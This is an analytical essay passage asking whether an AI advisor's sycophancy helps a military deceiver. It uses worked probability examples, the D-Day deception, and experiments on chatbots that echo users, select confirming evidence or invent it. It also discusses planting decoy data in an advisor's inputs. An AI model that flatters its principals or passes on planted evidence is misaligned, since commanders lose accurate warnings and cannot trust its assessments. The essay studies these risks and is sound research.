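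Buyers can't easily rank models by these tests. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in Fanous and colleagues' tests and the least sycophantic in Cheng and colleagues'. The two groups used different versions of Gemini, which may explain part of the reversal. But *PARROT* cites another set of tests in which models' scores on different kinds of sycophancy had correlations below 0.3, so a model's score on one kind would predict less than a tenth of the variation in scores on another.

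Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers to see which behaviours researchers had studied. Forty-four covered open agreement with checkable claims. Only 16 covered framing, hedging, selective evidence or omission that favours a user's view on a matter of judgement. An advisor that gave the north a reasonable probability but didn't mention the fuel trucks until the last paragraph would do well on most of the tests in the 44 papers on open agreement.

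## Whether fooling the leader is enough

Rates of sycophancy bear on only one step of the echo claim. In its strong form, the claim is that a deceiver who has fooled the general can stop worrying about what the advisor reads. Written out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. The deceiver knows or can guess what the general believes.
2. The general's belief reaches the advisor.
3. The advisor shifts towards that belief despite contrary evidence.
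4. The general counts the advisor's agreement as confirmation.
5. No other source corrects the error.

If each premise held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold together only 33% of the time. For all five to hold together 95% of the time, each would have to hold about 99% of the time. If a premise fails, the deception may still succeed for other reasons, but the deceiver has to do the work he hoped to skip, such as hiding the fuel trucks.

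Some versions of the claim need fewer premises. A stubborn general will keep his reserve in the north even if nothing confirms his view. In the weak form, the advisor only has to fail to protect him, which would be true even if he never read its answers.

### Knowing what the general believes

The Allies could read German messages about Calais, but most deceivers know much less about an enemy commander's thinking. A wrong guess about what he believes also does more harm to the deception when he has a sycophantic advisor, because the advisor reinforces his beliefs even when they are true. If the commander privately and correctly expects a southern crossing, the advisor will agree with him, and the decoys in the north will have to persuade them both.

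Suppose the advisor raises the deceiver's chance of success by 10 percentage points when the deceiver has guessed the general's belief correctly, and lowers it by 10 points when he has guessed wrong. The advisor then helps the deceiver, on average, only if the deceiver guesses right more than half the time. With two crossing sites and a good map, he probably can. In 1944, for example, anyone could see that Calais was the shortest crossing. A deceiver can also wait to choose his own site until he has some idea of what the general expects.

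The deceiver will find it harder to notice when the general changes his mind. If the general begins to doubt the northern story on the third day, a sycophantic advisor will begin to doubt it too, but the reserve will stay where it is until he orders it to move. The deceiver sees no movement and may conclude, as the Allies did about Norway, that the deception is working. So a plan that relies on the advisor's agreement needs up-to-date intelligence about what the general believes.

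### How the belief reaches the advisor

Generals might not type questions into chatbots themselves. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how a military might use such a system. Intelligence analysts ask it to find and rank targets. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, then asks again when the target seems about to move. The commander comes in at the end to weigh the risk of losing the target against the risk to civilians, and he never tells the system what he expects the enemy to do.

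His belief can still reach the model in several ways, most simply through a prompt that someone else writes. At the Monday briefing the general remarks that he expects the main attack in the north. His chief of staff records this in the planning guidance as "main enemy effort expected in the north", and on Thursday a captain pastes the guidance into a request for a threat assessment. A model could treat the expectation as an opinion if it were attributed to the general, but as a planning assumption it looks like a fact. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) allows for this by defining sycophancy so that a user's belief or assumption can trigger it even when it is implicit or presented as fact.

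The effect could also be weaker depending on how staff word their prompts. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when the user's input was not a question. A captain who asked "Where is the main crossing most likely?" would pass on much less of the general's view than one who pasted in the guidance.

Stored memory is another route, because some assistants keep notes about their users between conversations. If an aide mentioned the north on Monday, the assistant may still have that note on Thursday, even if the general has begun to waver. The assistant would then repeat a belief that the general no longer holds with much confidence, and he might take this as a reason to return to it.

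Standing instructions work similarly. An enthusiast writing in War on the Rocks describes dozens of AI agents in his basement that search for cheap computer hardware around the clock. They keep working even when he is out of reach, guided by their "commander's intent", a military term for a leader's statement of what he wants to achieve. This is a hobby, but an armed force that ran its agents this way would write the commander's view of the situation into their instructions once, and every later analysis would start from that view.

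The general's belief can also shape the evidence before any model reads it. Because he expects activity in the north, his staff send 40 of the next 50 drone flights there and 10 to the south. If a flight over either site finds suspicious vehicles 30% of the time, the flights will produce about 12 sightings in the north and 3 in the south, although both sites are equally busy. An advisor that only counted sightings would report four times as much activity in the north, but one that also had the flight log could work out that both sites had the same rate of sightings per flight.

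The obvious test for sycophancy, deleting the general's opinion from the prompt to see whether the answer changes, would miss this last route. The answer would stay the same because his opinion already influenced which photographs were chosen. The advisor has done nothing sycophantic, but it still tells the general what he already believes.

Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, describes a slower loop of the same kind in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*. The article appeared in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, a military research body. Planners build assumptions into a system, such as "prior behaviour predicts future intent". The system learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions, gives unusual scenarios low confidence scores and puts them in annexes that commanders don't read. Busy commanders accept what fits their doctrine because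 they only have to justify departing from it. On this account, the belief that the system repeats to the general may be one his whole army shares, and it may have formed years before the enemy put out any decoys.

The general's belief will therefore often reach the advisor in some form. But the version that arrives by the later routes is diluted or outdated, and a deceiver can't easily tell which version the advisor has received.

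### When the advisor has evidence of its own

Some advisors see only what the principal's office gives them. If the captain's summary mentions the bridging equipment and the radio traffic but leaves out the fuel trucks, even a perfect reasoner would rank the north first. The advisor will then follow the general nearly every time, as the strong form requires, but it does so because it has no other evidence, so better training wouldn't help.

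An advisor that reads the raw reports has a reason to disagree with the general, so his opinion has to outweigh the evidence to change its answer. Suppose the reports, properly weighed, leave the odds on the north at 0.4, a probability of 29%, as they did when the general allowed for decoys. His opinion would have to multiply those odds by more than 2.5 before the advisor put the north first. As a rough guide, the average shifts that Atwell and colleagues measured would move Claude Haiku 4.5 from 29% to only 32%, but would move the very small Llama 3.2 1B to 56% and change its answer.

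These averages come from a different task, but they suggest that an armed force could buy an advisor that a deceiver could not count on to agree with the leader, at least when the contrary evidence is fairly strong and the advisor has read it. Many systems fall between the two types because they can search all the reports but open only those that match the request.

The general may know something that isn't in the reports, which is a reason for the advisor to listen to him, but in a deception what he knows may come from the deceiver. If he expects the north because of the double agent's story, and the advisor has the same story in its files, an advisor that also gives weight to his opinion counts the story twice. It can avoid this only if it knows why he holds his view, so it would be more useful and much safer for him to tell it "I expect the north because of the agent" than just "I expect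 the north".

Access to raw reports also exposes the advisor to the decoys. In the experiments in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), even one piece of deceptive evidence could substantially increase a model's belief in a false claim. Ordinary fact-checking didn't help much, because the false evidence consisted of plausible but inconclusive arguments that are hard to disprove. A photograph of bridging equipment in the woods is hard to disprove for a similar reason, since the equipment really is there and only the inference to a northern attack is wrong.

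### What the general and his staff do with the answer

The general might not treat the advisor's agreement as confirmation. He may know that chatbots flatter people, or he may have been so sure that he barely read the answer. In the first case the advisor does him little harm, and in the second he was going to leave the reserve in the north anyway.

But he can discount the echo only if he recognises it. If the captain's prompt contained the planning guidance and the general sees only the finished assessment, the answer looks like independent work. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes the same danger for executives: an agreeable chatbot can take a chief executive's first preference, supply arguments for it, smooth out the inconsistencies and return it as a polished recommendation. Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly Bayesian reasoner grows more confident in a hypothesis,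 without getting any closer to the truth, if someone chooses his data to fit it. He goes wrong because he doesn't know how the data reached him.

The last premise is that nobody else corrects the mistake, which is a lot to assume about a large headquarters. Suppose three staff sections each have a 50% chance of recognising what the fuel trucks mean and persuading the general. If they work independently, all three fail only 12.5% of the time. But if they all rely on one advisor's summary, and it buries the trucks, they can all fail together. In the worst case, the three sections always succeed or fail together, and the chance that all three fail rises to 50%. The advisor could do this damage without changing the general's mind, by removing disagreement he would otherwise have heard.

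A warning can also arrive and make no difference. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues from the public record that American intelligence agencies did their job before the 2026 war with Iran. They warned of regional risks, including the vulnerability of the Strait of Hormuz, and produced analysis that complicated the case for war. The president went to war anyway. A deceiver doesn't need an AI advisor to silence a leader's agencies if the leader overrules them himself, and even an excellent AI advisor might not have stopped the president.

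### Three routes for the deceiver

The enemy in the river case could try to fool only the general, plant false reports only in the advisor's inputs, or do both. To compare these using invented figures, suppose the advisor starts at even odds. Some true evidence leaks out of the south and multiplies the odds on the north by 1/3. Planted reports multiply the odds on the north by 2.5 if they reach the advisor. The general's opinion multiplies the odds on whichever site he names by 2. The table gives the probability that the advisor puts on an attack in the north, when the attack is actually coming in the south.

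| What the general tells the advisor | Honest reports only | Planted reports as well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 45% |
| "I expect the north" (false) | 40% | 63% |
| "I expect the south" (true) | 14% | 29% |

To fool the general alone, the enemy would have to reach him through something the advisor never sees, such as a remark from a foreign diplomat at dinner. This needs the fewest decoys and the least knowledge of the general's computer systems. But in the table it leaves the advisor at 40%, still favouring the south. If the general's opinion multiplied the odds by 4 instead of 2, the figure would be 57%, and fooling the general would be enough. A second leak as strong as the first would bring it down to 31%, so the enemy would still have to hide his fuel trucks.

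Falsifying only the advisor's inputs makes sense if the general has no view yet, or if the enemy doesn't know what it is. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the People's Liberation Army already teaches its troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp them with noise. This method also works on a system with no user to please, such as a program that counts tanks in photographs. Sycophancy makes it less effective if the general is right. In the table, a general who correctly expects the south lowers a misled advisor's figure from 45% to 29%.

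Fooling both the general and the advisor is the only route in the table that succeeds. It may take hardly any more effort than fooling the general alone, because the same decoys can fool both. Drone photographs of the bridging equipment go into both the general's briefing and the advisor's files. So even if the echo claim were true, the enemy in the river case would need almost as many decoys. He could, however, skip the concealment in the south: the night marches, the radio silence, and the guns that shoot down drones.

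### An advisor at Hitler's headquarters

Suppose a German staff officer at the end of May 1944 could ask a language model where the main Allied landing would come. He gives it everything German intelligence has collected but doesn't mention Hitler's opinion. Then he asks again and adds that Hitler expects the landing at Calais.

The files would have contained much that the Allies wanted the Germans to find. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two U.S. Army officers, described the deception in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The Allies could not hide nearly two million troops and several thousand ships in southern England, so they left them visible and tried to influence how the Germans interpreted them. They gradually increased false radio traffic to imitate the last surge of planning before an invasion, and kept bombing other parts of Europe so that the air raids would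 not reveal the target. The real troops and ships were consistent with either landing site, and the Allies had planted most of the evidence that distinguished the two.

The model would therefore probably have answered "Calais" both times. Suppose the map alone gives Calais odds of 3 to 1, and the true signs of a Normandy landing divide those odds by 4, leaving 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 43%. If the agents' reports and the radio traffic then multiply the odds by 8, the probability of Calais rises to 86%. Adding Hitler's view, with the same factor of 2 as in the river case, raises it to 92%. The general staff would have made the same plans at either probability.

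On the days that spring when Hitler pointed to Normandy instead, his view would have lowered the figure to 75%. That still favours Calais, because the planted evidence outweighs his opinion whichever site he picks.

Without the planted evidence, the model puts the probability of Calais at 43% if Hitler gives no opinion, 60% if he expects Calais, and 27% if he expects Normandy, so his opinion decides which site the model favors. His opinion also decides this if the planted evidence is included but given little weight. With a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 for all of it, the probability of Calais is 69% if he expects Calais and 36% if he expects Normandy. A sycophantic advisor would therefore have mattered most to the Allies if their agents had been unconvincing.

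Without the invented army group in Kent, Hitler's view would have been harder to defend after 6 June, because an advisor that repeated it would have had to explain who was going to make the second landing.

No one can run this test properly on a current model, because every current model has been trained on accounts of D-Day. Changing the names might not be enough, since a famous general commanding a large army opposite the obvious beach is easy to recognise. But as a thought experiment, the test counts against the strong form. In the deception that the manuals use to teach Magruder's principle, the Allies had to fool the intelligence files as well as the leader, so they would also have fooled an advisor that had read those files.

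### What military writers have argued

Askew and Salinas reach a similar conclusion about future wars. They accept Magruder's principle, writing that adversaries trust intelligence that fits their existing biases, and say that deceivers must now fool "the AI algorithms that inform commanders and staffs" as well as the commanders. This seems to contradict the echo claim, but they may mean a different kind of AI. They describe AI as a pattern recogniser that performs badly in situations unlike its training data, and they don't discuss models that follow their users' opinions. They are surely right about software that identifies vehicles in images, but it is an open question whether a deceiver must also fool a chatbot that a captain briefs with the general's assumptions.

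Another suggested tactic is to overwhelm an enemy's AI with false signals until his staff stop trusting it. But a deceiver who hoped to benefit from the AI's agreement with the general would want the general to keep trusting it, so he would leave it working well on every other subject.

Other writers are more worried about agreement. Kwik, a researcher in international law, gives the example of a model that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The officer wanted to hear this, and no enemy had to deceive anyone. Kwik's prediction that such models will worsen commanders' biases follows fairly directly from the laboratory results, but his longer-term prediction of excessive trust has less evidence behind it.

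According to Liu's report in the South China Morning Post, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" in June 2026. The newspaper wrote that sycophantic models could enclose commanders in "information cocoons" by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk. A contributor to Small Wars Journal had similarly warned in April 2026 that human and machine bias could reinforce each other.

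Srivatsan goes further than any of them, because he thinks it has already happened. He also describes an opponent who behaves differently from the enemy at the river. He argues that an adversary who knows an army depends on AI can do something the models rate as very unlikely, such as closing a strait he has never closed before. This resembles Magruder's principle in that the adversary profits from an existing belief, though he doesn't need to plant any evidence. Srivatsan blames the resulting surprise on "self-inflicted blindness" rather than enemy skill.

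Rosen and Anderson-Samways list misleading inputs, sycophancy and users' confirmation bias as separate ways a system can fail. An enemy using Magruder's principle against an army with an AI advisor would be trying to cause all three at once. Defences that treat them one at a time could miss the combination.

### Whether it has ever happened

There is no public record of an AI advisor repeating back to a commander a belief that an enemy had planted or encouraged in him. Several incidents from 2026 look similar at first.

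The nearest case is a false alarm about a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before the plan was dropped. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the error to an analyst who prepared the report with the help of AI and misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The incident shows that a mistake made with AI can spread far through a military before anyone stops it, which bears on whether other sources would correct a fooled general. But it began with an analyst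 misidentifying a cargo, not with a model deferring to its principal.

Srivatsan cites four failures from the same war, including an American strike on a primary school in Minab. He blames satellite imagery taken before the building became a school, and treats the strike as an example of AI reinforcing old assumptions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, gives a more ordinary explanation. Investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information. This failure to pass on a correction did not require anyone to flatter a commander.

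Srivatsan's strongest claim is that planning tools "aligned with commander preferences" gave low confidence to an Iranian attack on the Gulf's economic infrastructure. This would be a case of an advisor echoing its principal, though still without a deceiver. But he quotes no prompts or outputs, so readers can't tell whether the tools followed the commanders or extrapolated from Iran's past behaviour. The AI also matters less if Just Security's account is right and the intelligence agencies had warned about the Strait of Hormuz, because the leaders then had the correct information from another source.

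The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users. Anthropic had no way to see how the military was using its model Claude, and its officials learned only afterwards that planners had used it for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. To establish a case, a historian would need the general's opinion from before he asked the model, the exact prompt, the reports the model read and the enemy's deception plan. Both governments would have to open their files, and the one behind the deception might not want to reveal a method that worked.

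### An experiment

Researchers could test much of the echo claim without waiting for those files. They could invent a few hundred river crossings, with fictional armies and terrain, and toss a coin to decide where the enemy will cross in each. They would write reports with known likelihood ratios, so they could calculate what an unbiased reader should conclude. One set of reports would contain only what the enemy's real preparations gave away. The other would contain the same information plus decoys at the wrong site.

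The advisor would read each set of reports three times, with the commander stating a true belief about the crossing, a false belief, or no view. This gives the six cases in the river table. If the strong form of the claim is right, a false belief will lead the advisor to name the wrong site almost every time, whether the reports are honest or planted. If Askew and Salinas are right, planted reports will affect the advisor's answer more than the commander's belief does. An unbiased advisor that knew the commander had read only those reports would give nearly the same answer whatever he believed.

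*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) is a useful starting point. It first recorded each model's answer without any hint, then added a different view and counted how often the model adopted it. On questions with known answers, however, the added view was always wrong. The river experiment avoids this problem by including true beliefs. It should also use Atwell and colleagues' third-party control.

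The number of leaks should also vary, from one to perhaps five. This would show whether the advisor changes sides as leaks accumulate or gives each new one less weight once the commander has spoken, as the strong form requires. If some advisors got only a staff summary and others got the raw reports or a search tool, the comparison would show how much the answer depends on access.

Testing models alone can't show what a general would do with the answer. To find out, the researchers would need to test officers who have to decide where to place a reserve. Each officer would receive a briefing that suggests either the true site or the false one, and would work alone, with a model, or with a human staff officer. The officers should be free to type whatever they like, so that the researchers can count how many reveal their belief unprompted. The study would need about 390 officers per group to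 have a good chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 50% to 60%. With about 90 per group, it could reliably detect only a rise to 70% or more.

The comparison between groups matters more than the model's own score because it tests the middle form of the echo claim. Even if the model agreed with every false belief it heard, officers who used it might leave the reserve at the wrong site no more often than officers who worked alone. They might still do worse than officers who had a human to argue with.

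## What an advisor's agreement is worth and how people treat it

Jones's Lemma is another maxim of military deception, named after R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. It holds that deception becomes harder as the number of channels available to the target increases. But within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe him. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2* repeats both parts of the lemma almost word for word.

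An AI advisor that always repeats the general's view may seem to give a headquarters another independent channel, but it doesn't. If the general at the river already has four independent channels, each with a 30% chance of exposing the plan to cross in the south, the chance that at least one exposes it is 76%. A fifth channel of the same quality would raise that to 83%. The advisor leaves it at 76%, because its answer is the same whatever the drones photograph. Under the second half of the lemma, it even helps the enemy, who controls this channel through the general without having to tamper with the advisor.

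An honest advisor that reads the same reports as everyone else isn't quite a fifth channel either. It might notice the fuel trucks that a tired officer overlooked, but it can't reveal anything missing from all four channels.

The Army manual also observes that successful deceptions often make the target do some work to obtain or interpret the evidence, which makes him less sceptical of it. An advisor can interpret the evidence for the general, who then receives the northern story as his own side's analysis.

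### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose an honest advisor agrees with the general 90% of the time when his belief is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. If the general gives the north a 70% chance, his odds are 2.33 to 1, and the advisor's agreement should raise them to 10.5 to 1, or 91%.

Now suppose the advisor agrees in 60% of cases whatever the reports contain, and answers honestly in the other 40%. It agrees with a true belief 96% of the time (60% plus 40% of 90%) and with a false one 68% of the time (60% plus 40% of 20%). The likelihood ratio falls to 96/68, or about 1.41, so its agreement should raise the general's confidence only from 70% to 77%.

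| Share of automatic agreement | Likelihood ratio of agreement | A 70% belief should rise to | Chance of a warning if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 91% | 80% |
| 30% | 2.11 | 83% | 56% |
| 60% | 1.41 | 77% | 32% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 72% | 8% |
| 100% | 1 | 70% | 0% |

If the general takes the 60% advisor for an honest one, he becomes 91% confident instead of 77%. Over many such occasions, he would expect to be wrong 9% of the time but would be wrong 23%. This matters if his plans depend on how confident he is. If he would send his reserve to the northern bank only when more than 85% confident, he would send it after misreading the agreement but hold it back if he had read the agreement correctly.

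The advisor also warns the general less often. If he is wrong, the chance of a warning drops from 80% to 32%. But each warning is as informative as one from an honest advisor, because automatic agreement removes false alarms in the same proportion as real ones. An honest advisor disagrees with 80% of false beliefs and 10% of true ones, and the sycophantic one with 32% and 4%. In both cases, disagreement is 8 times as likely when the belief is false, which is enough to cut the general's confidence from 70% to 23%. He should therefore give this advisor's agreement little weight and take its disagreement very seriously. If the advisor withholds disagreement mainly when the evidence against him is weak, the warnings it still gives deserve even more weight.

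These figures leave out the enemy's decoys, which can mislead an honest advisor too. If planted evidence makes an honest advisor agree with a false belief 60% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio for its agreement is only 1.5, about as low as with sycophancy alone. With both decoys and 60% automatic agreement, the ratio is 1.14, and the chance that the advisor warns the general of a false belief is 16%. A general who expects deception therefore has a reason to discount agreement even from an advisor who doesn't flatter him.

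Nobody has measured whether the 60% is right for a military advisor. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar model and puts the real rate at roughly 50–70%, citing Fanous and colleagues. But most of the changes of answer that Fanous and colleagues counted were from wrong to right, so their total is a poor measure of how often a model agrees regardless of the evidence. The rate in a headquarters could be far lower, and the table shows how much depends on that rate.

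### A long conversation

Chandra and colleagues simulated what happens when someone keeps talking to such a chatbot. The user starts by giving each side of a question a 50% chance. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which favours one side by 3 to 2. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. She updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

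The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened half the time with a fully sycophantic one. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial one. A chatbot limited to true evidence did less harm but still misled some users, because it could choose which truths to report.

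Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better, but some still went wrong. In theory, full knowledge should be a strong defence, because a perfect Bayesian who started at even odds and knew exactly how often the chatbot was sycophantic would become 99% certain of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from not knowing how the advisor chooses what to report. Real people may not use that knowledge even if they have it. In the studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery grew sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

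### People whose advisor agrees with them

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 online participants, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting with the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people's first guess in tasks like this is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another example. In most groups, an OpenAI chatbot, GPT-5.1, chose the example, and how it chose varied by group.

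| Source of the examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chatbot told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chatbot told to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction to please anyone, had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. About 94% of its users failed to find the rule, yet on average they ended up more confident. Its examples were valid, but someone who guesses "up by two" and sees 8-10-12 can't tell his guess from the real rule, because the example fits both. The same would happen to a general whose advisor listed every genuine sighting in the north.

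A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise therefore seems to matter less here than the choice of evidence. In the random group, 16% dropped out before the last confidence rating, against 2% in the group whose examples fitted their guesses, perhaps because the task was frustrating. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed, about a quarter of the random group would have found the rule. The larger problem is that the puzzle took about five minutes and nothing depended on the result.

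Participants had more at stake in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all. (Cheng also led the *ELEPHANT* study of quarrels.) In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

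People the chatbot agreed with felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points in the real disputes. They rated the agreeable chatbot's answers as better, trusted it 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

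When Cheng and colleagues labelled the same reply as the work of a person or of an AI, participants trusted the AI less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered the source objective, and participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". A general who has learned to discount flattery from ambitious colonels may therefore still be swayed by an AI's agreement if they think of software as neutral.

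However, the experiments compared endorsement only with criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Suppose people in a quarrel start at 4 on the scale. If endorsement raises them to 4.5 and criticism lowers them to 3.5, the sycophantic advisor has done harm. If endorsement leaves them at 4 and criticism lowers them to 3, the advisor has only failed to help. The gap is one point in both cases, so the experiments can't distinguish them. The first case would support the middle form of the echo claim, that an advisor makes deception easier, while the second would support only the weak form.

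Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found smaller effects when people discussed policy. They had 200 people talk to GPT-5.4-mini about three topics, including a four-day working week. They gave the model either no special instructions or instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree even if that meant being less accurate.

Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, although the evidence for differences across all four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, again with no significant difference between versions. Talking an opinion through may make people surer of it whoever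 they talk to.

People trusted the accurate version less, rating it 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model, and also found it less respectful and less satisfying. Naveed and Fain can't say whether the disagreement or the tone put people off, because their instructions changed both. Either way, an armed force that chose between advisors by asking officers which they preferred might well reject the one that was better at holding to correct answers under pressure.

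### The West Point cadets

The most relevant participants so far are the 236 cadets Kahn and colleagues tested in May 2025 at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually suggested an identification, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

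Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials), so the cadets' lower rates did not come from ignoring the AI altogether. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the source had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

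Military training may explain the cadets' resistance, but so may other differences between the groups. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can do a task themselves need advice less, though the difference in resistance remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The cadets also knew more about AI, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

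This experiment measured what people do when a machine contradicts them, whereas a sycophantic advisor agrees with them. If a cadet wrongly called an aircraft friendly and the AI agreed, he had no reason to switch, and the researchers did not record whether he became more confident. They also note that they tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The general's decision to leave his reserve in the north because the advisor played down the fuel trucks is closer to an error of omission.

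The cadets' caution could even hurt them at the river. A general who is wrong needs to change his mind when a good advisor contradicts him, and the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice.

### When AI weakens a false belief

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, very large for a short intervention. The result was surprising because many psychologists thought people held such beliefs for reasons that evidence could not affect.

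The follow-up *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why it worked. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory and the evidence. In one experiment with 903 people, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the chatbot about something else, such as cats and dogs.

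If we treat these averages as probabilities, the conversation had about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.47. A general who thought an attack in the north was 80% likely would come down to about 65% and would still expect the attack there. Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, so most moved in the right direction without changing sides. A single tailored message was nearly as effective as a conversation, lowering belief by 11.8 points.

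The other experiment, with 1,290 people, changed the conversation in one respect at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to use no facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

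Only removing facts and argument made a clear difference. The groups were too small to reveal differences of less than about six points, so the other changes may have had modest effects. The effect was slightly larger among people who trusted AI more, but even people with fairly low trust lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the comparison group. In the versions that used evidence, people who considered the theory very important to their worldview still lowered their belief by 8 points on average.

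*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about events that are still developing. Less is known for certain about such events, which makes them closer to a commander's situation. The same persuasive ability can also do harm, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates.

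### Correction and confirmation

These experiments seem to contradict the ones on sycophancy because the chatbots selected evidence differently. Costello and colleagues chose beliefs that were probably false and told the chatbot to argue against them. Batista and Griffiths gave their ordinary chatbot no such instruction, and it supplied examples that fitted whatever people had guessed. In both cases, people responded to the evidence they were shown.

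The chatbot in the version without facts still told people that their theory was false, but this verdict, along with some storytelling and appeals to empathy, lowered belief by only 3.8 points. People were right to give the verdict little weight, because a chatbot instructed to oppose every belief disagrees with true ones as often as with false ones. Its disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the agreement of a chatbot that always says yes. The facts an opposing chatbot cites can still be informative, because people can check them and because good facts are harder to find against a true belief than against a false one.

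Unlike the debunking chatbots, a corrective advisor at the river could not be told beforehand that its user was wrong. It would therefore have to work out the general's mistake from the reports and then point out the fuel trucks to him. It would also have less to draw on, because a model's training data contain decades of evidence against moon-landing conspiracy theories but nothing about last night's traffic on a southern track. If the only contrary evidence is one ambiguous photograph, a model can't make it stronger by arguing well.

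The general might also stop reading before the advisor finishes, whereas participants in these studies had signed up for a conversation and stayed for it. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that he might find an accurate advisor less respectful and still be influenced by it, though it can influence him only as long as he keeps consulting it.

### From volunteers to commanders

None of these experiments recruited commanders with staffs. Kahn and colleagues say mid- and late-career officers have yet to be tested, and they suggest experiments with teams. Some of the findings are more likely than others to apply to commanders with staffs.

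The effect of selected evidence probably carries over, since it can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Thirty years of military experience would help a general judge what the fuel trucks mean, but only if he hears about them. It might also make him ask what is missing, which the volunteers in the number puzzle had little reason to do.

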